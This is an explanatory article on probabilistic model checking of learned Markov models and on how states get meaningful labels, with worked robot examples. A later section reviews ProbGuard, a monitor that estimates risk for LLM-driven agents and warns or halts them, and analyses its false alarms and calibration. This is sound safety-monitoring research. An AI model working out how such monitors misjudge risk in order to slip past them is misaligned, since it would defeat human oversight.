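# Probabilistic model checking of learned models: what the states mean and how to write properties for them

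## Background: Markov models, state labels and temporal logic

Probabilistic model checking automatically calculates how likely a system is to meet a requirement. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and writes the requirement as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A program then computes the probability that the formula holds or, if the requirement sets a limit on that probability, checks whether the probability is within the limit. The calculation covers every run the model allows, including rare ones that a simulation might not produce in a million attempts.

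The first algorithms for probabilistic model checking date from the 1980s. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace them to an interest in randomised algorithms, which computers use to break ties with one another and which people had found hard to prove correct. The applications they survey include randomised algorithms, network protocols (one analysis of Bluetooth used chains with more than 10¹⁰ states), airbags, pacemakers and, in recent years, robots.

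In most of that work, a person designed the model and could say what each state stood for. When a learning algorithm produces the states, their meanings are no longer known from the design. A formula that mentions a "collision" is then only as useful as the evidence that the states labelled "collision" represent collisions.

### Markov chains and their labels

The simplest model is the Markov chain. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a tutorial chapter that shares its main title with their survey, define the discrete-time version as a tuple (S, s₀, P, L):

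- S is the set of states, and s₀ is the state in which every run begins.
- P is a matrix. Its entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, and each row sums to 1.
- L is the labelling function. For each state s, L(s) is the set of labels that are true in s. Logicians call these labels atomic propositions.

A run of the system is a path through the states, and the probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The next-step probabilities in P depend only on the current state, not on how the run reached it. This is called the Markov property. It is an assumption about the real system, and whether it is reasonable depends on how much information the modeller includes in each state.

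A robot is heading to a charging dock in a building where people walk about. From "clear" it docks with probability 0.6 or comes near a person with probability 0.4. From "near" it returns to "clear" with probability 0.9 or collides with probability 0.1. Docking and colliding both end the trip, so each of those two states leads back to itself with probability 1. Each of the four states has one label, its own name.

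Only the labelling function makes this a model of a robot in a building. The same matrix could describe a borrower who repays with probability 0.6 or falls behind with probability 0.4, and who, after falling behind, catches up with probability 0.9 or defaults with probability 0.1.

PRISM, one of the most widely used model checkers, has its own language for such models. The robot takes eleven lines:

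```
dtmc
module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> 0.6 : (s'=2) + 0.4 : (s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> 0.9 : (s'=0) + 0.1 : (s'=3);
  [] s>=2 -> true;
endmodule
label "clear"     = s=0;
label "near"      = s=1;
label "docked"    = s=2;
label "collision" = s=3;
```

The module defines the dynamics, and the last four lines define the labelling function. A property can also select states with an expression over the model's variables, such as `num_errors > 5`, an example from the PRISM manual. This works because whoever wrote the model defined `num_errors` to count errors.

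### PCTL and LTL

The central operator in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is P, which bounds a probability. The formula `P<=0.08 [ F "collision" ]` is true in a state if runs starting there reach a collision with probability at most 0.08. The part inside the brackets is a path formula, which is true or false of a single run. In PRISM, an engineer can also write `P=?` in place of `P<=0.08` to get the probability itself (*The P operator*, PRISM manual).

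Path formulas use a handful of temporal operators:

- X a ("next"): a is true in the second state of the run.
- a U b ("until"): b becomes true at some point, and a is true in every state before that point. If b never happens, the formula is false.
- F a ("eventually"): a becomes true at some point. This is short for "true U a", and its probability is the reachability probability of a.
- G a ("always"): a is true in every state of the run, which is the same as saying that "not a" never becomes true.

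U, F and G can also have step bounds. For example, F≤4 a means that a becomes true within four steps. The table gives some formulas for the robot and their probabilities starting from "clear". An exclamation mark means "not".

| Path formula | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| X near | The robot is near a person after one step | 0.4 |
| F collision | It collides at some point | 0.0625 |
| F≤4 collision | It collides within four steps | 0.0544 |
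| G !collision | It never collides | 0.9375 |
| !near U docked | It docks without having come near anyone | 0.6 |
| G F near | It comes near people again and again, without end | 0 |

The last row combines two temporal operators directly, which linear temporal logic (LTL) permits but PCTL does not. LTL describes single runs and lets the operators nest freely. G F a means "a happens infinitely often", and F G a means "from some point on, a is always true". In PCTL, each temporal operator must sit directly inside a P, so nesting one inside another requires another P. For example, `P>0.3 [ X P>0.1 [ F "collision" ] ]` means that, with probability above 0.3, the next state is one from which the risk of a collision exceeds 0.1. This is true for the robot, because "near" is such a state and the robot goes there with probability 0.4. PRISM accepts both logics and mixtures of them.

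Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the formal semantics recursively, from the outer operators to the inner ones. The recursion ends at a single clause for labels, under which a state s satisfies a label a exactly when a belongs to L(s). Everything above that clause is logic and probability theory, so a mistake in L passes through the whole calculation and no later step can detect it.

### From a requirement to a number

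*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, divides the work into three steps. The user builds the model, the tool checks properties on it, and the user studies diagnostic output such as the best strategy. A requirement usually starts as an ordinary sentence, such as "the robot should hardly ever hit anybody". The engineers have to turn this into a formula by deciding what counts as a hit, what period the requirement covers, and how rare hits must be. If they limit the probability of a collision to 0.08 over a whole trip, the property is `P<=0.08 [ F "collision" ]`.

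To check it, let x(s) be the probability of ever colliding when the run starts in state s. In the collision state x is 1, and in the docked state it is 0. For the other two states, the value is the average of the values one step later, weighted by the probabilities of the steps:

x(clear) = 0.4 · x(near)

x(near) = 0.9 · x(clear) + 0.1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(clear) = 0.36 · x(clear) + 0.04. Then 0.64 · x(clear) = 0.04, and x(clear) = 0.0625. This is below 0.08, so the requirement holds.

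The other unknown, x(near), is 0.15625, well above the limit, so a robot that starts its trip next to a person would fail the same requirement. Whether a requirement holds depends on the starting state, and PRISM by default reports the value for the model's initial state.

Adding up the probabilities of all paths that end in a collision gives the same result. The shortest path goes from "clear" to "near" to "collision" and has probability 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.04. Each extra loop from "clear" to "near" and back multiplies this by 0.36, and the series 0.04 + 0.0144 + 0.005184 + … sums to 0.0625. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use such a sum in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* for a three-state chain in which each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise starts over, and the probability of eventually succeeding is 1.

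Model checkers solve the same kind of equations for larger models, but some states need separate treatment. The docked state, for example, leads only to itself, so its equation is x(docked) = x(docked), which any number solves. A model checker therefore first searches the model's graph for states that cannot reach the target and sets their values to 0. For an LTL formula, the tool also translates the formula into an automaton that tracks how much of the formula a run has fulfilled so far. It then combines the automaton with the chain and finds the sets of states that a run can enter but never leave. This again leaves a system of linear equations to solve.

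Solving such a system exactly is slow for large models, so the tools mostly iterate. They start from 0 and apply the equations repeatedly, which for the robot gives 0.04 after two rounds, 0.0544 after four and 0.0596 after six. Stopping too soon can give a noticeably wrong answer. Volk and colleagues show this with a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. Optimal play wins with probability 0.6314, but when they loosened Storm's precision setting from 0.000001 to 0.1, the tool returned 0.5815.

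The orchard model also shows where labels usually come from. The full game has about 22,500 states, which is far too many to inspect, but nobody has to because each state records how much fruit is left on each tree, where the raven stands and what the die shows. The modellers wrote a short function that reads this record and attaches the label "PlayersWon" or "RavenWon" once the game is over. In the query `Pmax=? [ F "PlayersWon" ]`, the label means that the players have won, because the people who defined the states also wrote the function.

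### Choices and policies

That query uses "max" because the orchard game involves choices. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with actions. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. The model does not specify which action is taken. According to Forejt and colleagues, this freedom can represent a controller's decisions, an environment whose behaviour is unknown, or parts of the system that the modeller chose to leave open.

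A policy chooses the action at each step of an MDP. The choice may be random and may depend on the whole history of the run so far; under a memoryless policy, it depends only on the current state. Fixing a policy leaves only probabilistic transitions, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain. The states of this chain are the finite histories of the MDP, and each history has the labels of its last state. If the policy is memoryless, the chain can be reduced to the original states with their original labels.

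Without a fixed policy, a question such as "how likely is a collision?" has no single answer. It has a lowest and a highest one. Write Pr(σ, s, ψ) for the probability that a run from state s satisfies the path formula ψ in the chain that policy σ induces. Then

Pmin(s, ψ) = the infimum of Pr(σ, s, ψ) over all policies σ

Pmax(s, ψ) = the supremum of Pr(σ, s, ψ) over all policies σ

The infimum is the greatest lower bound, and the supremum is the least upper bound. A formula with a P operator holds in an MDP only if its bound holds under every policy. The tool therefore computes Pmax to check an upper limit on the probability of a bad event, and Pmin to check a lower limit on the probability of a good event.

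Suppose the robot can also slow down when it is near a person, after which it returns to "clear" with probability 0.98 and collides with probability 0.02. If it always slows down, the equations give a collision probability of 0.008 / 0.608, or about 0.013. If it never does, they give 0.0625 as before. These are the minimum and maximum over all policies, so the requirement of at most 0.08 holds whatever the robot does. With a limit of 0.05, the requirement would not hold for every policy, but always slowing down would meet it. Engineers who control the robot can have the tool search for such a policy, which is called controller synthesis.

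For plain reachability, there is always an optimal policy that is memoryless and does not randomise. With a step bound, the optimal choice in a state may depend on how many steps are left. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid of six squares, whose best chance of reaching a goal square within one, two or three steps is 0.8, 0.96 and 0.99 respectively. To achieve 0.99, the robot has to choose differently in the same square depending on how many steps it has left.

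A trained policy, such as a neural network, is one of these policies, so its values lie between the minimum and the maximum. To find them, an engineer has to examine the chain that the policy induces. Volk and colleagues do this for the strategy that is best for winning the orchard game. Under that strategy, the probability that the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives is 0.77, compared with 0.91 under a strategy aimed at picking cherries. Computing the 0.77 required no new labels, because the game's states already had a label for "all cherries picked".

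### What goes missing when the model is learned

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, surveyed methods for producing evidence that a machine-learned component is safe enough for its use. One of their criteria is that this evidence be "contextually relevant", meaning that test cases and formal properties should correspond to things that matter in the system's real surroundings. In their example of a self-driving car, a proof that the car's vision tolerates changes in image contrast is less meaningful than one that it tolerates changes in the weather. They found that the methods of the time supported this criterion poorly, and that most aimed to cover as many cases as possible.

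They distinguish MDPs devised by domain experts from those learned from data. The states of an expert's model are "nominally associated" with operating conditions of the real system, so people can write the requirements in temporal logic and check them with a probabilistic model checker. When the model is learned from data, it is hard to map its states to real situations, and constructing meaningful properties is an open challenge (MV06 in their list). "Nominally" is apt, since an expert can also mislabel a state. But the expert had a situation in mind for each state, and a colleague can ask what it was.

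If the four label lines were deleted from the robot's PRISM program, someone unfamiliar with the model could still compute that the run reaches state 1 with probability 0.4, state 2 with 0.9375 and state 3 with 0.0625. They could not tell from the program which of these figures is the risk of a collision, and so could not tell whether the robot meets a limit of 0.08, since only the figure for state 3 is below it. A model checker will not report an error if they guess the wrong state.

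Ashmore and colleagues describe MV06 in two different ways. In their text it concerns MDP models learned from data, but in their table of open challenges it concerns the states of model-free reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and model-free methods do this without a model of how the environment responds. These are different problems because different parts of the tuple are missing.

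A learned MDP has transition probabilities but may lack a trustworthy labelling function. A model checker can compute a number for any formula over any labels, but without trustworthy labels it is unclear what the number refers to. Model-free learning produces a policy but no transition probabilities, so a model checker cannot be applied, even if the states have clear meanings.

An automatic gearbox is an example of the second case. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017), a NASA report, considers a gearbox controller that learns without a model. Its state consists of the car's speed, the engine speed in bands of 500 revolutions per minute, and the current gear, so the meaning of each state is clear. One requirement is that the controller never shifts down in first gear, which an engineer can check by looking at the action the policy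 picks in each first-gear state. Another is that the controller never drives the engine above 6,000 revolutions per minute. This depends on which state each action leads to, and without a model of the environment, any action might lead to any state.

They propose learning a model of the environment alongside the policy and verifying a probabilistic version of the requirement, for example that the probability of exceeding 6,000 revolutions is at most 10⁻⁵. They point out that this relies heavily on the training environment being representative of the one in which the gearbox will work. For the gearbox, the learned model supplies the missing transition probabilities and can keep the physical quantities as its states, so the engineer can still tell which states are dangerous. For a policy that works from raw camera images, a learned model also supplies the probabilities, but the engineer still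 has to find out which states are dangerous.

### Four things that learning can supply

"Learned model" is a loose term, and the labels fare differently depending on which part the learning algorithm supplied.

Learning may supply only the transition probabilities, over states that people have already named. In their 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a model of professional football, which uses event data from matches to estimate the probabilities of moving between areas of the pitch and of passing or shooting. Counting events changes the transition probabilities P but does not change the labelling L, so the states keep the labels their designers assigned. The risk is that the estimated probabilities are wrong. An engineer who distrusts them can enter intervals instead of single values and, as PRISM's *Uncertain Models* describes, compute the lowest and highest probability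 of satisfying a property that the intervals permit.

The states themselves may come from data, when an algorithm groups similar observations, or merges histories that seem to continue in the same way, and treats each group as a state. These states start without labels, so someone has to examine the observations in each group to decide which labels apply. A group that contains both collisions and near misses fits neither label. The same survey describes related work on an app with thousands of users. Machine learning on logged traces (records of what each user did, in order) produced Markov chains for patterns of activity, and analysts then expressed their hypotheses about the users as formulas over those chains.

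A learned policy is less of a problem if it acts in a labelled MDP. The induced Markov chain inherits the MDP's labels, so "collision" means the same thing under a neural network policy as under any other. Model-free training does not provide such an MDP.

The hardest case is the latent state, a vector of numbers inside a neural network that summarizes the network's inputs so far. If the robot learned to steer from camera images, its software might have no variable for "near a person", only hundreds of numbers that change as it moves. A latent state has no labels until people build a second function that maps vectors to facts about the world, and any mistakes in that function become mistakes in L.

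## States defined by named conditions before learning

If people define the states before learning, nobody has to interpret them afterwards. Experts list yes/no conditions about the system, such as "a person is within one metre" or "the bumper is pressed". Each combination of answers is one state of the model, and a learning algorithm estimates only the probabilities of moving between states.

Computer scientists call this predicate abstraction. A predicate is a condition that is true or false of a situation. A common reference is Graf and Saïdi's *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (1997). Given conditions φ₁, …, φₙ, the abstraction maps a concrete situation v to the vector (φ₁(v), …, φₙ(v)), where each entry is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. There are at most 2ⁿ such vectors. The labelling function can be read directly from the vectors, because the label for φᵢ holds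 in exactly the states whose i-th entry is 1.

For the robot on its way to the charging dock, the conditions could be "near", "collision" and "docked". The four-state model uses four of their eight possible combinations. It leaves out, for example, "near" together with "docked", which occurs when somebody walks past the robot while it charges. The expert has to decide whether that combination matters, and can do so without any data by thinking about the building.

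### A verified plan for a learner to follow

*Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) pairs a small model, whose states are named, with a reinforcement learner that works in a much larger model. The main example is a robot that collects up to six flags in a building and then has to reach a goal area. Cameras watch four of the doorways, and the mission ends if one detects the robot. The robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.75, written `P>=0.75 [ F goal ]` in PCTL, and must collect more than two flags on average.

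The learner's MDP has 14,976 states because it distinguishes every position on the floor. The abstract MDP has 448 states, each combining a room or hall with the flags collected so far, and each action is a move to a neighbouring room or hall. The researchers generated 10,000 random policies for this smaller model, and PRISM found that 14 met both requirements. They picked three of these with different trade-offs between safety and collecting flags.

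A chosen abstract policy then restricts the learner. If the policy never enters Room A, for example, the learner cannot take the action "north" on the square just outside that room's door. It still has to find out where the flags are and which part of each doorway is safest to cross. The three abstract policies had computed probabilities of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.78 of reaching the goal, and the policies learned under them reached it at the same rates. Without restrictions, the learner's rate was only 0.72, even with 200 times as many training episodes.

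In this method, people specify the abstract model's states and probabilities, and the learner produces only the detailed policy. The labels are therefore reliable, but the abstract model may not match the detailed problem. A companion paper, *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-critical Applications*, makes two assumptions about this match. The abstract model must contain all the information needed to apply a safe abstract policy fully to the detailed problem, and that information must be accurate. If either assumption fails, the learner may be less safe than PRISM calculated.

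The cameras show how much depends on the second assumption. Each watched doorway has one part in direct view of the camera, one in partial view and one almost hidden. For the doorway between Hall A and Room A, the detection probabilities are 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06 respectively. The abstract model includes only the 0.06, on the assumption that a learner with enough training will find the almost hidden part. If a learner stops training early and walks through the part in direct view, its risk of detection is three times the value in the model. Mason and colleagues acknowledge that a suboptimal policy may break the safety requirements. The label "Hall A" is correct in either case, but the probability of leaving Hall A undetected depends on what the detailed policy does there.

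Mason and colleagues planned to have the learner report discrepancies when an assumption fails. For instance, if the abstract policy required an action that was unavailable in the real environment, the program would revise the abstract model and PRISM would check it again. They were still developing this in 2017. An unavailable action is easy to notice. A camera missing from the abstract model would be harder to detect, because the learner would only get caught more often than predicted, and it would take many runs to distinguish this from bad luck.

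The close match between computed and measured probabilities is little evidence that the assumptions would hold in a real building, because the researchers wrote both the simulated building and the abstract model and used the same camera probabilities in each. The match does show that restricting the learner's actions works as intended.

Their second experiment has the same limitation. It concerns a system that prompts a person with dementia through washing their hands, and its states come from yes/no labels such as "soaped" and "rinsed". The probability of calling a caregiver had to lie between 0.05 and 0.2. The three policies they tried had computed values of 0.08, 0.13 and 0.17, and the learned versions gave 0.08, 0.13 and 0.18. However, the researchers set the probabilities of progress and relapse themselves, based on how complex each step is, so a real patient might fit every label and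 still relapse far more often.

### Named states with predicted probabilities

The probabilities may also need to differ between cases, such as patients of different ages. In *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, Maaz and Chan (2025) keep the states fixed and use machine-learning models to calculate the chain's starting distribution, transition probabilities or state rewards from a list of features. The task is then to find the highest or lowest value of a property over a group of inputs, such as all patients over 65.

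Suppose a learned model predicts, from the robot's speed, the probability q that it collides when it is near a person. The equations for the risk over the whole trip become

x(clear) = 0.4 · x(near)

x(near) = (1 − q) · x(clear) + q

and their solution is x(clear) = 0.4q / (0.6 + 0.4q). If q ranges from 0.02 to 0.1 over the permitted speeds, the risk ranges from 0.013 to 0.0625, and the robot meets its limit of 0.08 at every one of them. If a higher speed raises q to 0.15, the risk is 0.091 and the robot fails.

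Larger models are much harder because the second equation multiplies two unknowns, q and x(clear). This makes the search a bilinear program, a type of optimisation problem with no known fast general method. Maaz and Chan first work out the range of each prediction and use those ranges to bound the chain's values, which leaves a standard solver far less to search. With decision trees of depth 8, this cut the average time from 665 seconds to 1.7 seconds. The method still often ran out of time on neural networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons.

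Their case study follows people who have had a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Its 20 states are based on the modified Rankin scale, which grades a patient's condition from 0 (perfect health) to 6 (death). The states record the grade at discharge, in the first year and in later years, as well as death. A decision tree, trained on data from 22,017 cardiac arrests in Canada, predicts the grade at discharge from facts such as age, sex and the time before defibrillation. In this example the learned model therefore sets only the starting distribution, and the transition probabilities come from the medical literature. Maaz and Chan found that the best-case net monetary benefit, a health economics measure that weighs health gains against costs, was about 50% higher for men than for women.

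Clinicians defined the scale, so the meaning of "discharged with grade 3" is already known. But the optimum is exact only for the decision tree. If the tree predicts badly for some type of patient, the solver returns exact bounds on those bad predictions. A search for the most extreme case may also end at a combination of features that was rare in the training data, where the tree is least reliable.

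### From a safety rule to an alert

In *ProbGuard* (2025, revised August 2026), Wang, Poskitt and colleagues present a monitor for agents driven by large language models. The monitor learns all of its transition probabilities from recorded runs, estimates the risk ahead, and intervenes before the agent does something dangerous. In their main example, a household robot turns on the stove to cook dinner and then gets a second task, such as fetching a parcel from the porch. The safety rule is that the robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

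1. **Conditions.** ProbGuard takes these from the rule: "stove on", "agent in kitchen" and "time away has reached the limit". The unsafe state is the one in which the stove is on, the agent is elsewhere and the limit has passed.
2. **Pruning.** Three conditions give eight combinations, and ProbGuard drops those that cannot occur. If the clock resets when the agent returns, for example, the agent cannot be in the kitchen with the limit exceeded, which leaves six. Experts also rule out impossible transitions. In the driving model, a car that has collided cannot go on to reach its destination.
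3. **Counting.** Each recorded run becomes a sequence of states, and the program counts how often each state follows each other state. In the example, "stove off, agent in kitchen" occurs 184 times and the stove comes on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability is 31/184, or 16.85%.
4. **Smoothing.** The program adds 1 to the count of every permitted transition, so that a transition missing from the records does not count as impossible. If the state had four permitted successors, the estimate would become 32/188, or 17.0%, and an unobserved transition would get 1/188, or 0.5%.
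5. **Query.** PRISM computes `P=? [ G !unsafe ]`, the probability of staying safe from the current state onwards.
6. **Alert.** ProbGuard intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ, so a higher threshold makes it stricter. In the example, the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9. ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule, the current state and the risky transition. It can also be set to halt the agent.

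Smoothing barely changes the estimated probabilities for a state with 184 observations, but it can change those for a rare state substantially. If a state occurs only five times and has four permitted successors, an unobserved transition gets a probability of 1/9, or 11%. If that transition leads to the unsafe state, this 11% risk comes entirely from the smoothing rule.

The query in step 5 also has no time limit, so if the unsafe state can be reached from every state, an endless run will reach it with probability 1. The chain therefore needs a state in which the task has ended safely, or the query needs a step limit, which Wang and colleagues allow for.

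Since the chain does not change during monitoring, each state has a single probability, and ProbGuard can calculate them all in advance. The monitor is then a lookup table, which had at most 32 states in the timing tests and took under 50 milliseconds to consult. Changing the threshold only changes which states trigger an alert. The agent also gets the same probability one minute after leaving the kitchen as after nine, because both moments belong to the same state. Adding the condition "time away has reached five minutes" would separate them, but each state would then have fewer observations.

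Taking the conditions from the rule does not always produce a useful model. The driving version has a rule against collisions whose only condition is that no collision has occurred. A model built from that condition alone would have two states and give the same risk at every moment before a crash. In a left-turn test, Wang and colleagues report a collision risk of 47.15% for a slow car when no road user ahead has priority, and 56.78% when one does. Their driving model must therefore include conditions that are not in the collision rule. Somebody has to identify what tends to precede a collision and write it into the abstraction. The abstraction took about 250 lines of Python for driving and 200 for the household tasks.

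### Household tests

In the household tests, GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, controlled a simulated robot. Wang and colleagues learned one chain per task, each from 30 runs. The last column of the table shows the rate of unsafe outcomes divided by the rate of completed tasks.

| Monitoring | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Unsafe per completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0.68 |
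| Halt below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.60 |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.52 |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 0.26 |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 0.25 |
| Re-prompt below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.29 |

ProbGuard lowers the ratio of unsafe outcomes to completed tasks from about 0.68 to about 0.25. Cancelling tasks at random would reduce both in the same proportion and leave the ratio about the same, so ProbGuard's probabilities do separate more dangerous states from less dangerous ones. However, they stop doing so when the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9. That change halves both rates, which is about what cancelling half of the remaining tasks at random would do.

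Re-prompting looks more useful than halting, because it removes about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes and keeps about four fifths of the completed tasks. But these results come from one model on one set of simulated tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents, and ProbGuard was the only one built on a probabilistic model. The review gave the evidence for seven of the field's nine principal claims the lowest certainty rating, because each of those claims rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

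### False alarms and calibration

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, an autonomous driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or collision, ProbGuard always gave a warning beforehand. At a threshold of 0.3, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across scenarios. At 0.7, the longest was 38.66 seconds.

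They then ran it on safe drives from six scenarios, including pedestrian crossings and lane changes. The false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The 38.66 seconds therefore comes from a setting at which the monitor raised an alarm on every safe drive, and a monitor that raises an alarm on every drive will do so before any accident, often long before.

A probability is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. Of all the moments at which the model gives a 70% chance of staying safe, about 70% should be followed by a safe drive. Wang and colleagues call their outputs "well-calibrated", but they report no such comparison. The false-alarm rates allow a rough check. Let u be the share of drives that end in a violation. At a threshold of 0.5, alarms sound on 75% of the safe drives, which is a share of 0.75 · (1 − u) of all drives, and on at most u of the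 unsafe ones. When an alarm first sounds, the model puts the chance of staying safe below one half. If the model is calibrated, then fewer than half of the drives with alarms end safely, and so

0.75 · (1 − u) < u

which gives u > 0.43. The probabilities can only be calibrated for a collection of drives in which more than 43% end in a violation. The figure is rough, because the false-alarm rates rest on six scenarios.

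That share may be realistic for stress tests, and the violation scenarios came from a tool that generates diverse traffic violations, but it is not realistic for everyday driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strictness of a high threshold and partly to estimation error in the learned model. By the calculation above, strictness can explain them only if violations are about as common as that share. An output of 0.5 on an ordinary road therefore does not mean an even chance of an accident. It can still be a useful warning score if someone sets the threshold by experiment, as Wang and colleagues did when they recommended 0.3.

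Estimation error is likely to be large too, since each driving chain also came from only 30 runs. Wang and colleagues calculate how many runs they would need for a PAC bound, which would guarantee with 95% confidence that the computed probability is within 0.1 of the true one. Driving would need 185 to 1,016 runs, but only for the reachability property that the monitor checks and with smoothing switched off. With smoothing, it would need impractically many, because the simulated car stays in the same state in more than 99.9% of steps and the data contain very few of the transitions that matter. The household tasks, where smoothing stays on, would need 530 to about 100,000 runs.

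For comparison, simply counting how many of 30 runs stayed safe would give an estimate guaranteed only to within about 0.25 at the same confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound. That margin is larger than the gap between the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this shortfall and explain that they wanted to see whether the monitor helps when data are scarce. The household results do not depend on the guarantee, because they come from counting what the agent did, but the individual probabilities that ProbGuard shows to a user have no such independent support.

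### Learning while the agent runs

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and does not update it. The chain describes an agent that receives no warnings, so 0.86 estimates the risk if ProbGuard does not intervene, not the risk that remains after a warning. If a developer replaces the language model, the old counts may no longer describe the agent at all.

According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentGuard, which *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) credits to Koohestani, learns an MDP of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs and uses probabilistic model checking to check quantitative properties of that MDP as it does so. New observations can therefore correct the probabilities when the agent's behaviour changes. However, early estimates will rest on very little data, and later estimates will take time to reflect a sudden change in behaviour.

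How the states are defined matters even more with online learning, because the model may go uninspected between updates. If people fix the conditions beforehand, as in ProbGuard, new data change only the probabilities, so a formula about the stove keeps its meaning. If the program can create states for unfamiliar behaviour, each new state needs a label before a formula can refer to it, and this has to happen while the agent is running. Dantas and colleagues describe how AgentGuard learns and checks its model but not how it defines the states, so an engineer would have to find that out before writing properties for it.

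### Dangers without a condition

If nobody wrote a condition for a danger before learning, the model cannot represent that danger. Suppose a small child wanders into the kitchen while the robot is cooking and touches a hot pan. Because the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen, ProbGuard would assign this moment to the same safe state as uneventful moments at the stove. It might compute a 99% chance of staying safe. More runs would make that figure more precise but would not make it account for the danger to the child. Wang and colleagues likewise note that their PAC guarantee covers estimation error but not errors from an inadequate abstraction.

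A condition can also be included in the model but evaluated wrongly. The driving model gets facts such as the colour of a traffic light from Apollo's perception software. If the software mistakes red for green, the monitor looks up the probability for a state the car is not in.

Experts cannot simply list every condition they can think of, because each extra condition can double the number of states. Ten conditions allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. Thirty recorded runs would visit only a tiny fraction of a million states, and the probabilities for the unvisited states would come entirely from smoothing.

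## States inferred from recorded behaviour

A model built from named conditions cannot distinguish two moments that satisfy the same conditions, such as one minute and nine minutes away from the lit stove in ProbGuard's example. An algorithm that infers states from recordings can assign these moments to different states, because different events tend to follow them.

The learning algorithm takes a set of traces, each a sequence of labels such as "clear, near, clear, docked". Several states of the resulting model may have the same label. The number depends on how much the traces differ in what follows that label.

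### Merging the nodes of a tree

Many of these algorithms follow ALERGIA, which dates from 1994. AALERGIA, from Mao, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Probabilistic Automata for Model Checking*, adapts it to produce Markov chains that a model checker can read. The chains are deterministic, which here means that no state has two possible successors with the same label. A sequence of labels therefore leads to exactly one state. The algorithm has four steps:

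1. Build a tree with one node for every sequence of labels that begins at least one trace. The node's count n is the number of traces that begin this way.
2. Compare pairs of nodes. Two nodes are compatible if they end in the same label and their recorded futures are similar enough.
3. Merge compatible nodes by redirecting the arrow into the second node to the first, and adding the counts of the second node and its descendants to those of the first. Continue until no compatible pairs remain.
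4. Divide each count by the count of the node before it, which gives the transition probabilities.

For the comparison in step 2, let Pr(u, w) be the share of the traces reaching node u that continue with the sequence w. Nodes u and v have similar futures if, for every w,

|Pr(u, w) − Pr(v, w)| < √(6ε · ln n(u) / n(u)) + √(6ε · ln n(v) / n(v))

The margin on the right shrinks as the counts grow, so more data makes the test stricter. The user can also adjust ε, with a larger value leading to more merging and a smaller model.

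In *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) work through a merge on 100 short traces from a protocol that hides who is visiting a website by passing messages among many users before delivery. The label is 0 until eavesdroppers observe the true sender a second time, and 1 from then on.

| Trace | Number of runs |
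|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 88 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 8 |

All 100 runs begin with 0, 0. The next label is 0 in 90 of them and 1 in the other 10. Of the 90 runs that reach 0, 0, 0, two continue with 1. The nodes for 0, 0 and for 0, 0, 0 both end in the label 0. If the algorithm merges them, the combined node has a count of 100 + 90 = 190, and its successor with label 1 has a count of 10 + 2 = 12. The probability of moving from 0 to 1 is then 12/190, or about 0.063. The chain stays in the combined node with the remaining probability of 178/190, because the arrow that led from the first node to the second now leads back to the first.

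The example assumes that the two nodes pass the test, and at ε = 1 they must, because the margin is 0.53 + 0.55 = 1.08 and two probabilities never differ by more than 1. The algorithm would merge any two nodes with these counts and the same label, including these two, whose frequencies of 0.10 and 0.022 differ by a factor of more than four. If each node had a count of 1,000, the margin would be 0.41, falling to 0.15 at 10,000 and 0.05 at 100,000. The proof that AALERGIA converges to the true model requires ε to be above 1, and with ε that high the test misses most differences until the data set is very large.

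AALERGIA tries various values of ε and keeps the model with the best Bayesian information criterion, a score that rises with the likelihood of the recorded traces and falls with each extra state. The search assumes that the score has a single peak as ε varies. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, plotted the score for several systems and found that it often has several peaks, so the search can settle on a poor value. They propose a genetic algorithm that searches directly over ways of merging the nodes.

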